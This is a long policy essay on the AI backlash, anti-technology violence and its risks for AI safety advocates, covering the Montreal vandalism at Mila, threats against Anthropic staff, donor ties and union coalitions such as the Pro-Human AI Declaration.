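Safety advocates are probably better off when people talk about a general "backlash" than about "anti-technology extremism". The backlash includes anger over water, electricity bills and jobs, so safety advocates are only a small part of it. The extremism label is more dangerous for them because a hostile official could apply it to a protest group. The experts who use the label have tried to prevent this. Lubrano counts both job loss and existential risk among the legitimate concerns about technology. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes PauseAI and Stop AI as reflecting "genuine public concern, not extremism". An official could still adopt the label and ignore these caveats.

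### Fear of technology and support for violence

A 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence* found "a robust association" between fear of technology and approval of political violence among American adults, as Abrams reports in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (GNET, 2026). This doesn't show that the fear came first, because people who distrust every institution may be more inclined both to fear technology and to approve of violence. Far more people also approve of violence in a survey than would commit it.

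"Technological fear" is also a broad term that could include fear of surveillance, job loss and extinction. The reported association does not separate these fears, but for safety advocates this is the most important distinction. If fear of extinction accounts for most of the link, that would support critics who say warnings of catastrophe are dangerous. If fear of job loss accounts for most of it, the advocates' main message has little to do with the problem, though they might still add to the problem by campaigning on job loss.

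*Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* (Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs, University of Vienna, 2026) reports experiments in the United States and Britain in which participants who were told that AI replaces jobs expressed significantly less trust in democratic institutions. Because the researchers controlled what people heard, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey correlation. But they measured trust and political engagement, not support for violence. Engagement also fell, which could mean that frightened workers are more likely to give up on politics than to fight. This is only mildly reassuring, because workers who give up on voting and lobbying have also abandoned the lawful remedies.

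Fear for jobs is far too common to identify likely attackers. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. Slightly fewer, 44.6%, feared being unemployed, so some people evidently worry more about what AI will do to others than about their own jobs.

Anger at AI has not raised support for political violence across the country. Polls earlier in 2026 found that anger growing among young people, but support for political violence fell in the middle of the year, according to a preprint listed on UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*. A small group could still have become more willing to use violence without raising the national average.

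### The executives' own forecasts

A militant worker looking for a frightening prediction about jobs could quote the technology industry instead of a safety group. The Week cites a warning from AI's creators that AI will eliminate half of white-collar jobs in five years. Nolan writes that technology executives have spent years presenting AI as dangerous and almost certain to cause mass unemployment, while also citing it as a reason for cutting staff. She thinks the public has accepted their account.

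She connects this with a Gallup poll published in April 2026, in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year. Gallup attributed the increase to fear that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs. The technology writer Brian Merchant, quoted in The Week, complained that executives issue such warnings and then seem shocked when people listen.

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, the political scientist who set out the theory of the accountability gap in *Beyond Misuse*, goes further, arguing that disruption at work and the way technology executives talk combine to leave some people feeling that violence is their only recourse (Combs, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, 2026). On this view, the most harmful part of the executives' message is that the change is inevitable. Granulo similarly suggests telling people that AI's future "is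 not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it (LMU, *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, 2026).

This gives safety advocates a reasonable defense. An executive who says that half of office jobs will disappear whatever anyone does leaves the listener with nothing to do about it. PauseAI predicts even worse outcomes, but it also tells people that governments can prevent them and asks people to go to a demonstration. The defense is weaker for advocates who say that catastrophe is almost certain or that politicians will never act.

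The executives can also defend their forecasts, much as safety advocates defend warnings about extinction. If large job losses are coming, people need to hear about them in time to prepare, and workers who learned later that the companies had kept quiet would probably be angrier. Nolan suspects that fear is also good marketing, but a forecast can help sales and still be true. It is also hard to show that the forecasts cause the anger. The Gallup figures show that young people fear for entry-level jobs, but a graduate who has sent out 200 applications has reason to be afraid without hearing an executive's forecast.

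Some people inside the industry accept part of the criticism. "Roon", a pseudonymous poster whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI labs were "burning huge amounts of the commons on public trust" to win minor points against each other.

### If a laid-off worker damaged a data center

Suppose a bank lays off a clerk and tells investors that AI will do her work. Months later she breaks into a data center at night and damages equipment, but injures nobody. Police find a statement in which she quotes an AI executive's forecast about white-collar jobs and does not mention extinction.

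Reporters would probably go to the executive first, because she quoted him. He could answer that he had only given a warning and that the bank had decided to lay her off. The data center might not run the software that replaced her. His answer would be stronger if he had talked about job losses as a problem for governments to solve, and weaker if he had used them to sell his product to banks. It would also matter whether AI took over her work or the bank used it as an excuse for cuts it wanted anyway. Populist politicians would blame the company in either case.

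If the clerk belonged to a union, unions would face questions, especially if hers had campaigned against AI at the bank. Opponents would then quote Liz Shuler's remark about a "revolution" and leave out that Shuler was warning employers. If the clerk had no union, like most American office workers, labor leaders could argue that she turned to sabotage because nobody was bargaining for her. Construction unions would have their own reason to condemn her, since their members build data centers.

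Anyone blaming safety advocates would have to connect them to the attacker. The weakest connection would be that she and the advocates oppose the same companies. A safety group's joint statement with her union would be easier to turn into a headline, but would show only that the two organizations agreed on a policy. An account in her name on a safety group's chat server would be more damaging, as PauseAI found in April.

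The source of the quotation could also matter. If the clerk took the forecast from a newspaper interview, people would trace it to the executive. If police found it on a safety group's leaflet in her bag, reporters would probably name the group, even though the group had only repeated what the executive said. Advocates take this risk when they use executives' job forecasts to recruit supporters.

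The group's responsibility would depend on whether anyone in it had told her that lawful protest was useless or praised sabotage, and whether anyone knew what she was planning and, if so, warned the police. A group that had encouraged her would deserve blame even if her only motive was the lost job, but a group that had told her to stop and reported her would not, even if she had attended every meeting. Investigators might need months to establish these facts, while the first accusations over the attack on Altman's home came two days after it.

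Suppose her statement also contained one sentence about human extinction. The layoff might still explain nearly everything she did, but the people who blamed the "doomers" in April would have a quotation to use. A trial might eventually show that she began reading about extinction only after she lost her job, but by then some legislators and donors would probably have distanced themselves from safety groups.

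## Mila and Anthropic as targets

An angry worker might attack safety advocates, not just embarrass them, if he thought they belonged to the same elite as the AI companies. Mila and Anthropic offer a partial test of this, because both warn about AI while helping to build it, and both had trouble with AI's opponents in 2026. Mila is a research institute in Montreal whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the most prominent scientists warning that AI could escape human control. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to develop AI more safely, and the company now sells some of the most capable models in the world.

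### The vandalism in Montreal

Around 11:45 p.m. on September 15, 2026, about ten people smashed several windows at Mila's offices and sprayed graffiti on the building, according to police quoted in The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Officers arrested a 25-year-old woman nearby. They later released her without conditions, according to Wilkins' *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026). Vandals also hit an AI company's building nearby. One slogan they left read "burn the data centers".

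ALL IN, Canada's largest AI conference, opened in the city the next day. Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* (2026) mentioned both events in its headline, and the timing was probably no coincidence. Activists had published a call to demonstrate against the conference, which they saw as a meeting of the country's capitalist class. They complained about the land, water and power that data centers use, and about military AI in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran. They also objected to a startup whose glasses instruct workers task by task and record what they do, and to another that wants to bring driverless robots to Canada's extractive industry. Work was therefore among their grievances, but they wrote about surveillance and automation in general and didn't mention specific job losses or extinction.

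The call suggested tactics ranging from leaflets and workplace walkouts to graffiti and direct action against technology, and left the choice to the reader. That might have encouraged somebody to break windows, but the call did not name Mila, its writers may never have met the vandals, and nobody seems to have claimed responsibility.

### Bengio's warnings and Mila's ties to industry

Anyone looking for the AI industry in Montreal would soon find Mila. It describes itself as the world's largest academic center for deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, with a community of more than 1,500. Mila has support from the Canadian and Quebec governments and welcomed Canada's national AI strategy. It also co-organized the 2025 ALL IN event, which drew more than 6,500 people from about 40 countries. Bengio no longer leads Mila's research. Hugo Larochelle is now the scientific director,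 according to World Press Freedom Canada.

Most of the evidence suggests that the vandals chose Mila because they saw it as part of the AI industry. They came on the eve of a conference that Mila had helped run a year earlier, they wrote about data centers, and someone also hit an AI company nearby. Montreal had also seen similar vandalism that presumably had nothing to do with existential risk. BetaKit's *Has the AI “techlash” reached Canada?* describes how vandals struck an automated bakery in the city twice within months and left the words "action anti tech".

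Someone might still have picked Mila because of its warnings. Reporters described only one slogan out of many, and another could have been about Bengio. The activists who called the demonstration also put "responsible AI" in scornful quotation marks when they complained that IBM would be promoting it at the conference. Mila lists responsible AI among its research priorities. People who share that scorn may therefore see its work on risks as public relations for the industry, though this is a guess based only on the quotation marks.

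The vandals may not have known who Bengio is, or may not have cared. Either way, his warnings did not protect the building. That should worry safety researchers inside companies and large institutes more than a nonprofit that doesn't build AI. Nobody has shown that the vandals would have targeted one.

### A PauseAI member in the crowd

The demonstration the next day was more encouraging for advocates in one way. *« On vit dans une dystopie »* (Maari, 2026) describes a crowd, many of them masked, shouting that everybody hates AI and chanting "burn down data centers". One speaker had come from Sherbrooke to oppose a huge data center planned 600 meters from people's homes. Jeremy Eliosoff, a member of PauseAI's Canadian group, also attended. He told Maari that what recent whistleblowers had said worried him, and that he was in a way glad the subject was becoming mainstream.

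Nobody seems to have treated Eliosoff as an agent of the industry. He was only one man, and most of the crowd probably didn't know what PauseAI was. But a person who opposes AI because it might kill everyone could evidently stand beside people who oppose it because of water, noise and war.

His presence also created the other risk, that PauseAI would be blamed for what the crowd said and did. The demonstration ended in a confrontation with police, and a photojournalist says officers pepper-sprayed and beat him. A hostile commentator could blame PauseAI using only a photograph of one of its members in a crowd calling for arson. PauseAI's rules against violence do not cover what other people at a protest chant.

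Reporters had already begun to connect the vandalism with fear of extinction. Wilkins opened his article with public anxiety about an "AI doomsday", although the slogan he quoted was about data centers. Maari described the attack on Mila as part of a wider protest movement, then discussed a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI would kill everyone. Neither reporter accused safety advocates of anything, but within days of vandals smashing the windows of an institute founded by a leading safety advocate, readers could get the impression that warnings like his had helped cause the attack.

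### Threats against Anthropic's staff

On April 15, 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office with an envelope addressed to a senior executive. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reconstructed the incident from records they had seen for their *Wall Street Journal* article, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. The incident ended without violence or an arrest, and it is hard to tell whether the man meant to threaten the executive or believed he was helping.

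The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat to torture employees' children as "punishment" for an alleged theft. Ellis and colleagues found that San Francisco police responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Liferaft, a company that monitors the web for corporate clients, counted seven times as many threats against AI executives and data centers in May as in late February, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026). The increase is alarming but hard to interpret, because Liferaft sells protection against such threats, the initial number could have been very small, and the attack on Altman's home during that period probably set off a good deal of violent talk. Il Post attributes the hostility mainly to the belief that AI threatens jobs, the environment and social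 stability.

The individual cases look different. Anthropic reported threats to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which retells the *San Francisco Standard*'s reporting from police records. In five of those cases, people had typed the threat into a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, or with customer support. In June a man in Oklahoma who was angry about a refund wrote that he would come to the office with a pistol. He later said that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" in reporting him, and he still uses Claude. In July a user threatened to bomb the headquarters. When the *Standard* later emailed that user, they wrote back about the damage AI does to people with "neurodivergent profiles". A third user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had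 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights", then told a reporter he had been joking.

None of those three people is known to have lost work to AI. Anthropic's talk about safety doesn't seem to have made any of them more or less inclined to attack it. The refund dispute could have happened at any software company. The number of reports also depends partly on how Anthropic operates, since an AI company can find threats in its customers' conversations that a bank or a retailer would never see.

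### The reports that Anthropic was tracking activists

In September several outlets reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor opponents of AI. The story began with Daniel Boguslaw's investigation in *The American Prospect* on September 9. Common Dreams retold it the same day in *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026). A day later, Krištopaitytė stressed in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (2026) that the company lists activism as a "global threat".

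That phrase comes from an Anthropic job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, paid $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. The advertisement listed activism among those threats, along with terrorism, crime and hostile governments. Boguslaw's other main source was a podcast from the year before, in which two Anthropic security managers discussed their work. One said that Samdesk, an outside alert service, had warned them that protesters had moved a demonstration earlier, which gave them an hour to keep a visiting executive away from it. The other said he wanted security to become more "predictive". Boguslaw describes this approach as "pre-crime", the term in the headlines, but the term does not appear in anything he quotes from the company.

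Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. In July it had told the *Wall Street Journal* that it follows "concerning behavior over time" through a "person-of-interest process" to notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous. The *Journal* reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people whose conduct the company later reported to police.

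The evidence is weaker than the word "system" suggests. It shows a commercial alert service, a list of worrying individuals and a job opening, which many large companies probably have. A company whose staff receive death threats has good reason to want to know when a crowd will gather outside its offices. Boguslaw does not identify any peaceful activist on whom Anthropic kept a file.

But the advertisement deserves some of the criticism. It listed activism, most of which is lawful, alongside terrorism, so the job as advertised would include studying PauseAI's organizers. Anthropic's reports to police raise a similar problem. The San Francisco Focal reported that the company gave officers users' names, phone numbers and billing addresses even when its own security staff doubted the threat. It cited its own policy when it refused to show officers the messages from the man who mentioned a rifle,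 so they could not judge the danger themselves. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, sympathized somewhat with the company because it could face serious liability if it kept quiet and a crime followed. He also said that AI companies come under more pressure to report too many people "as they become more hated", according to Common Dreams.

If Anthropic monitors the activists who want it to stop, it is hard to argue that safety advocates are a branch of the company. But the monitoring also makes a company known for caution look much like any other corporation worried about protesters, and this will do some damage to the reputations of advocates who praise Anthropic or used to work there.

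A labor dispute in the same weeks had a similar effect. The contract security guards who patrol the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI authorized a strike over stalled pay talks. Anthropic advised its employees to work from home, as TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* reported in August. At a rally, the president of the guards' union asked who could survive on $22 an hour in San Francisco. Guards on that wage know Anthropic mainly as a rich client that benefits from their low pay, and its views on existential risk do not make that pay easier to live on.

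### Donors and careers in common

Someone trying to prove that safety advocates and AI companies are a single elite would start with their financial ties. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that is PauseAI's largest funder, and led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation has long been the largest source of AI safety grants, invested in the same round. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then the most famous donor in effective altruism, put about $500 million of his companies' money into Anthropic. His 2023 fraud conviction badly damaged the movement's reputation.

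People also move between the two sides. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, and ran it for years before he joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Many less prominent researchers have moved between nonprofits and AI companies as part of the "inside game".

Much of this has an innocent explanation. Few people worried about AI ten years ago, and fewer still had money to spend on it, so the same people keep appearing. Some of them invested in Anthropic because they hoped a more careful company would set an example. But they still have a conflict of interest. A donor who owns part of an AI company gets richer as AI spreads, even if he gives the proceeds to people who want to slow it down. A worker who learned this after losing her job would have reason to ask whose side he was on.

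Industry figures who dislike regulation make their own version of the complaint. They call the network of donors, nonprofits and researchers a "doomer industrial complex", meaning that a few billionaires have paid for the appearance of widespread alarm. Garry Tan made a similar criticism after the attack on Altman's home, when he described an ideology "backed by billions". This complaint helps defend the companies, but a militant who hates them could use the facts in it just as well.

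### The charge of insularity

Critics on the left care more about whom AI safety leaves out than about who pays for it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) follow earlier researchers in describing the field as a "dynamic, yet insular" community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and overlapping sources of funding. They argue that this community decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. As an example, they quote Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When asked in 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that such issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is extinct.

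They also tried to measure the problem by using language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4% and overtook research on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

That gap comes partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category and defined ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, so they would probably have classified a safety paper about unemployment or discrimination as ethics. The two fields do seem to be separate, though. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which mapped co-authorship among 4,564 researchers, starts from that separation and looks for ways to end it.

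What safety advocates say in conversation may do more to turn an unemployed illustrator against them than papers on language models do. In *AI populism's warning shots*, the writer Jasmine Sun (2026) recalls telling people in AI safety in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effects on work. One replied, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." She adds that some safety organizations have since changed their minds and sought unlikely allies. Her evidence is a few conversations, but repeating an answer like that at a union meeting could hurt safety advocates more than showing a table of donors.

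### AI populism

The term AI populism also comes from Sun's essay. She defines it as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" and not only as a normal technology. Populists believe the billionaires behind AI want to use it to lay people off and watch them. They object to the power behind AI, so it doesn't matter to them whether a chatbot is useful. Sun's examples of AI populism include blocking data centers, hunting for AI use among artists and, at the extreme, assassination attempts.

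A person with this view has little reason to study the differences between AI companies. Many of the people Sun talks to group OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech", and she thinks only people who follow the subject closely know how the companies' policies differ. She writes that AI's opponents also see Amodei as two-faced, though less so than Altman, because he publicly worries about workers while profiting from their replacements. By that standard, a sincere warning from someone inside a company makes that person look worse, because it shows they knew about the harm to workers.

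Even careful critics misclassify safety groups. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter who covers the AI industry, counts Americans for Responsible Innovation among AI's "boosters" because it wants the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. But the group lobbies for stronger safeguards on AI, and the companies' allies usually regard it as an opponent. Someone who smashes windows is unlikely to classify these groups more accurately than Boguslaw does.

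Sun expects more violence, partly because of an argument by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey. In *The Technology Trap*, Frey argues that people judge a technology by how it affects their income. Hand-loom weavers, for example, fought the power loom because it took their work. If Frey is right, a displaced worker will care mostly about who gained from the change. An unpaid volunteer who campaigns against AI gained nothing, but a safety researcher with shares in Anthropic may have gained a great deal.

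### Resignations and protests at the labs

There is also evidence that the public can tell critics from builders, at least when the critics give something up. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The scientist who leads Anthropic's alignment research, who stayed at the company, publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity (Axios, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*).

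The two men believed much the same thing but were in very different positions. Axios observed that when a lab warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". It is harder to suspect either of someone who has just given up his job. Common Dreams, a left-wing outlet that had attacked Anthropic for monitoring activists, also reported Coxon's resignation and warning. Here, people who distrusted the company could use a safety researcher's words against it.

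Street protesters have a stronger claim to be outsiders. Stop AI's members went to OpenAI's doors and let police arrest them. PauseAI asks governments to halt the work that makes AI investors rich. Neither fact disproves the donors' ties to Anthropic, and PauseAI takes money from the institute Tallinn co-founded. But an AI populist who met these protesters outside a lab would probably take them for allies, as the crowd in Montreal seems to have done with Eliosoff.

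None of the attacks in Indianapolis, San Francisco, Montreal or Europe targeted a nonprofit that works only on AI risk. This is mildly reassuring, but militants may have spared such groups because they had never heard of them. A safety nonprofit usually has a rented office and a website, and it doesn't take people's jobs or disturb their sleep. Smaller threats could also have gone unnoticed, because a nonprofit that receives a frightening email may not tell reporters. If advocates succeed in building a mass movement, they will lose whatever protection obscurity gives them.

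### The "AI-loyalists" scenario

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that most accounts of AI's future wrongly treat people as passive while machines gradually take over. He expects conflict and imagines the public dividing into two hostile blocs. "AI-loyalists" would be people whose living depends on AI's growth, including entrepreneurs and the employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers. "Anti-AI radicals" would be people who knew AI mainly through lost jobs, exclusion or a loss of control over their own lives, and they would come to define themselves against the loyalists.

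Jedlička does not say which bloc safety advocates would join. He defines loyalists by money, not opinion, so a union electrician who builds data centers would be a loyalist and a PauseAI volunteer would not. A safety researcher at Anthropic would be one because of her salary, even if she spent every working day trying to make AI less dangerous. Elsewhere he counts warnings about existential risk, and hunger strikes to halt frontier development, among the early signs of resistance to AI. Advocates outside the companies would therefore mostly be on the radicals' side, and those inside them on the loyalists'.

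Safety advocates who work inside AI organizations would be more exposed than those outside. Jedlička suggests that a revolt could target the "perceived enablers" of AI, and he names researchers as well as companies. He compares them with the scientists whom the public came to associate with modern weapons. He also allows that a backlash could instead target people who try to restrain AI, which would threaten the advocates outside.

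The forecast depends on AI destroying or degrading a great many jobs, or at least on people believing that it has, since he thinks whom the public blames for a layoff matters more than what caused it. It also depends on governments failing to share the gains or protect workers. He thinks the European Union, with its stronger social security, might avoid the worst, and he accepts the conflict could end peacefully. He gives no probability or date, and he uses the Luddites and the Swing Riots, in which English farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, as illustrations rather than proof.

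The scenario's weakest assumption seems to be that people take the side that pays them. Coxon's resignation shows that they don't always do so, and many union members oppose the data centers that other union members build. The blocs would probably be much less clearly divided than the scenario suggests, and advocates would have some influence over where others placed them. A researcher who publicly supported workers' demands while employed at an AI company might still face suspicion, but she would be harder to hate than one who had called lost jobs a short-term harm.

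## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the unions that signed it

So far, the coalition between AI safety advocates and unions has consisted mostly of joint endorsements. Unions and AI safety advocates supported the same unsuccessful California bill in 2024, endorsed the same statement of principles in March 2026, and signed the same letter to Congress that spring. These ties are loose, but critics would point to them if a union member attacked an AI company.

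### An actors' union and SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers of the most advanced AI models liable for disasters if they had not put appropriate safeguards in place. It would have required them to test for dangers such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. It would also have protected employees who reported problems. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was a co-sponsor.

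Two large unions backed the bill, although nothing in it dealt with wages or layoffs. The Verge reported in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) that they were the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly two million members, and SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters, stunt performers and other entertainment workers.

SAG-AFTRA had already fought over AI in its 2023 strike, which won a rule that studios must get performers' informed consent before making digital replicas of them, and must pay them. When the union wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on September 9, 2024, its lobbyist cited fake pornographic images of members made with AI. The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, told Variety that it supported the bill because it had "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI". He also liked that the bill covered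 only systems powerful enough to cause mass harm. The union had never taken a position on AI risks outside entertainment, and the other Hollywood unions took no position on the bill.

The legislature had already passed the bill when SAG-AFTRA wrote, so the union can't take credit for its passage. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several large investors opposed it. Newsom vetoed it at the end of September, saying it addressed a real problem in the wrong way. Earlier that month he had gone to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two bills on digital replicas that the union wanted. This suggests that the union had influence on its members' own issue but could not easily use it to help with someone else's. This is only one case, though, and the replica bills probably faced much weaker opposition from AI companies.

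### Who convened the declaration and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause, next convened the effort that produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate the effort, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Participants drafted the declaration at several in-person workshops, and the coalition then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The version on the institute's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is dated January 26 to 28. The institute released the declaration on March 4.

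The declaration's 33 principles fall under five headings, which cover human control over AI, monopolies and other concentrations of power, childhood and family life, personal liberty, and the legal responsibility of AI companies.

The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, lists three labor bodies among the supporters: SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology arm. Other signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security advisor; the head of the National Association of Evangelicals; and the consumer group Public Citizen. According to the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 908 people and 313 organizations have now signed.

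Signing the declaration commits signatories to little, since they agree only "with the spirit" of its principles. Only the Future of Life Institute signed the preamble, so the unions' signatures don't cover the passage closest to their concerns, a warning about a "race to replace" people in most jobs.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute was even more cautious. It published a supplemental statement that also supported "the spirit" of the principles but affirmed only the five headings by name. To fill what it saw as gaps, it added that work is essential to human dignity and that workers must have a say in when and how companies develop AI. It then listed the eight policies that the AFL-CIO's convention adopted in June. The statement does not mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. So the largest American labor federation has, through a subsidiary, lent its name to a safety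 group's declaration without clearly endorsing the clause safety advocates care about most.

### What the clauses offer each side

That clause would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Several other clauses also come from the safety movement. Powerful systems would need an off-switch, and designers could not let them copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control would need an independent review before development. Teachers and actors would benefit from these rules only as members of the public.

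The declaration does less for workers. One principle is that AI's economic benefits should be "shared broadly". Another would require democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work, so that companies could not make them alone. A third would hold AI systems in health care, law and similar professions to the same duties as human professionals, which might make it harder for a hospital to replace a nurse with a cheap AI system. None of the 33 principles mentions unions, collective bargaining, wages or layoffs, which is probably why the Tech Institute wanted its own statement.

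Safety advocates and unions can both use the clauses on control and responsibility. The first principle says people should choose "how and whether" to hand decisions to AI. A safety researcher would probably read this as a rule about systems that nobody can override, and a warehouse worker as a rule about software that fires people. The accountability section would bar companies from using AI as a "liability shield" and require that people can find out who is responsible when a system causes harm. If Veilleux-Lepage is right that automation makes people angrier when they cannot tell who took their jobs, such rules might also make violence slightly less likely, though nobody drafted them for that purpose.

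Most of the remaining principles are meant to protect children, privacy and family life, or deal with chatbots that deceive or addict their users. These presumably mattered most to the religious and conservative signatories.

Tegmark, who once dismissed present-day harms as unimportant beside extinction, now connects the two concerns. At the declaration's launch he said that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". If so, a union that wants to protect jobs has a reason to oppose superintelligence even if it thinks talk of extinction is science fiction. But much less capable systems can also replace many workers, and a ban on superintelligence would leave those systems on the market.

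### The letter to Congress

A few weeks later, labor took the lead on a letter urging Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI law. The organizers were the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Economic Policy Institute (a think tank close to unions), and two groups called We Build Progress and Workshop. The 40 original signers, listed in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), included the AFL-CIO, SEIU, and unions of teachers, public employees, communications workers, grocery workers and screenwriters. Two groups that lobby for AI safeguards, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also signed.

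The signers wanted Congress to set national baseline protections focused on workers' rights and livelihoods. They insisted that these be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. That demand was aimed at President Trump, who had issued an executive order in December 2025 to block state AI laws and released a framework for national legislation the following March that the signers thought would severely limit the states. They also asked a new House Democratic commission on AI to listen to members who know labor issues. The letter did not endorse a particular bill.

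It does not mention existential risk. The signers cited polls showing that large majorities in both parties wanted to keep existing rules on AI security, but the harms they described were discrimination, surveillance and economic insecurity. The passage on state laws was the main reason a safety group could sign. States had begun to regulate the most advanced models while Congress had not, so a federal ban on state rules would have hurt safety advocates as much as unions.

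The organizers added the Future of Life Institute's name to the letter on May 7, after they had delivered it. This was less than four weeks after the attack on Altman's home, and commentators were still blaming "doomers". The AFL-CIO and its partners evidently did not consider the institute too toxic to be listed with them. The addition is better evidence of whether unions blamed safety advocates for the attack than any post on X, because the organizers could easily have left the list as it was. The evidence is still limited, since adding a name to a web page takes little effort and the unions may never have discussed the attack.

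### Gains and concessions

The advocates gained access to people they could not have reached on their own. The Future of Life Institute has about 35 full-time staff, while the teachers' union has nearly two million members. Shuler told the news site Semafor that the AFL-CIO was using its local labor councils to bring members to state legislatures, and that it would try to make AI a "driving issue" in the next elections. An AFL-CIO poll found that workers trust unions more than anyone else to protect them from AI. The AFL-CIO has a stake in that result, but even a weaker finding would be useful to a movement that few workers have heard of. The advocates have no promise, however, that any of those members will vote or lobby on superintelligence.

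For unions, the benefits were expertise and publicity. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists, signed the declaration, and people trust them on technical questions that a union can't easily answer. In February, the institute also launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In a poll it commissioned of 1,004 likely voters, 80% chose human control with strong oversight over fast, lightly regulated AI, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. An advocacy group's own poll may favor its position, but a union negotiator would still find it useful. The advertising money was for the institute's own campaign, so it helps unions only where their message is the same as the institute's.

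The advocates had to change how they talk. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the declaration. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, instead warned that AI companies would destroy jobs and leave enormous power with "a handful of billionaires and their machines". The letter to Congress accused the Trump administration of doing the bidding of "tech oligarchs". This is the language of AI populism, which is awkward for an institute whose co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Militants might be less likely to regard advocates who talk this way as part of the elite. But if someone later attacked a billionaire, critics could quote the advocates' statements about billionaires as well as those about extinction.

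Unions conceded very little by signing, and SAG-AFTRA soon showed how little it felt bound by the declaration. On March 26, about three weeks after the declaration came out, it welcomed the Trump framework that the letter to Congress would later attack. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* and Kornick (2026), in *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy as 'protections for human creativity'*, both quoted its statement. The union wanted protection for its members' voices and likenesses, and the framework recognized that aim. SAG-AFTRA did not sign the letter. Its position was consistent with its priorities, since it had always cared most about digital replicas, but safety advocates should probably not count on it in a fight over state laws.

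The teachers' union is also in a slightly odd position, because it has endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence while training its members in AI with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the prohibition would restrict.

### Whether the alliance has changed any law

Unions and safety advocates cannot clearly claim to have passed any law together. SB 1047 failed. California later enacted a milder successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the groups that StateScoop named as urging Newsom to sign it were digital-rights and technology-policy organizations. Unions may have helped, though nothing suggests that their support was decisive.

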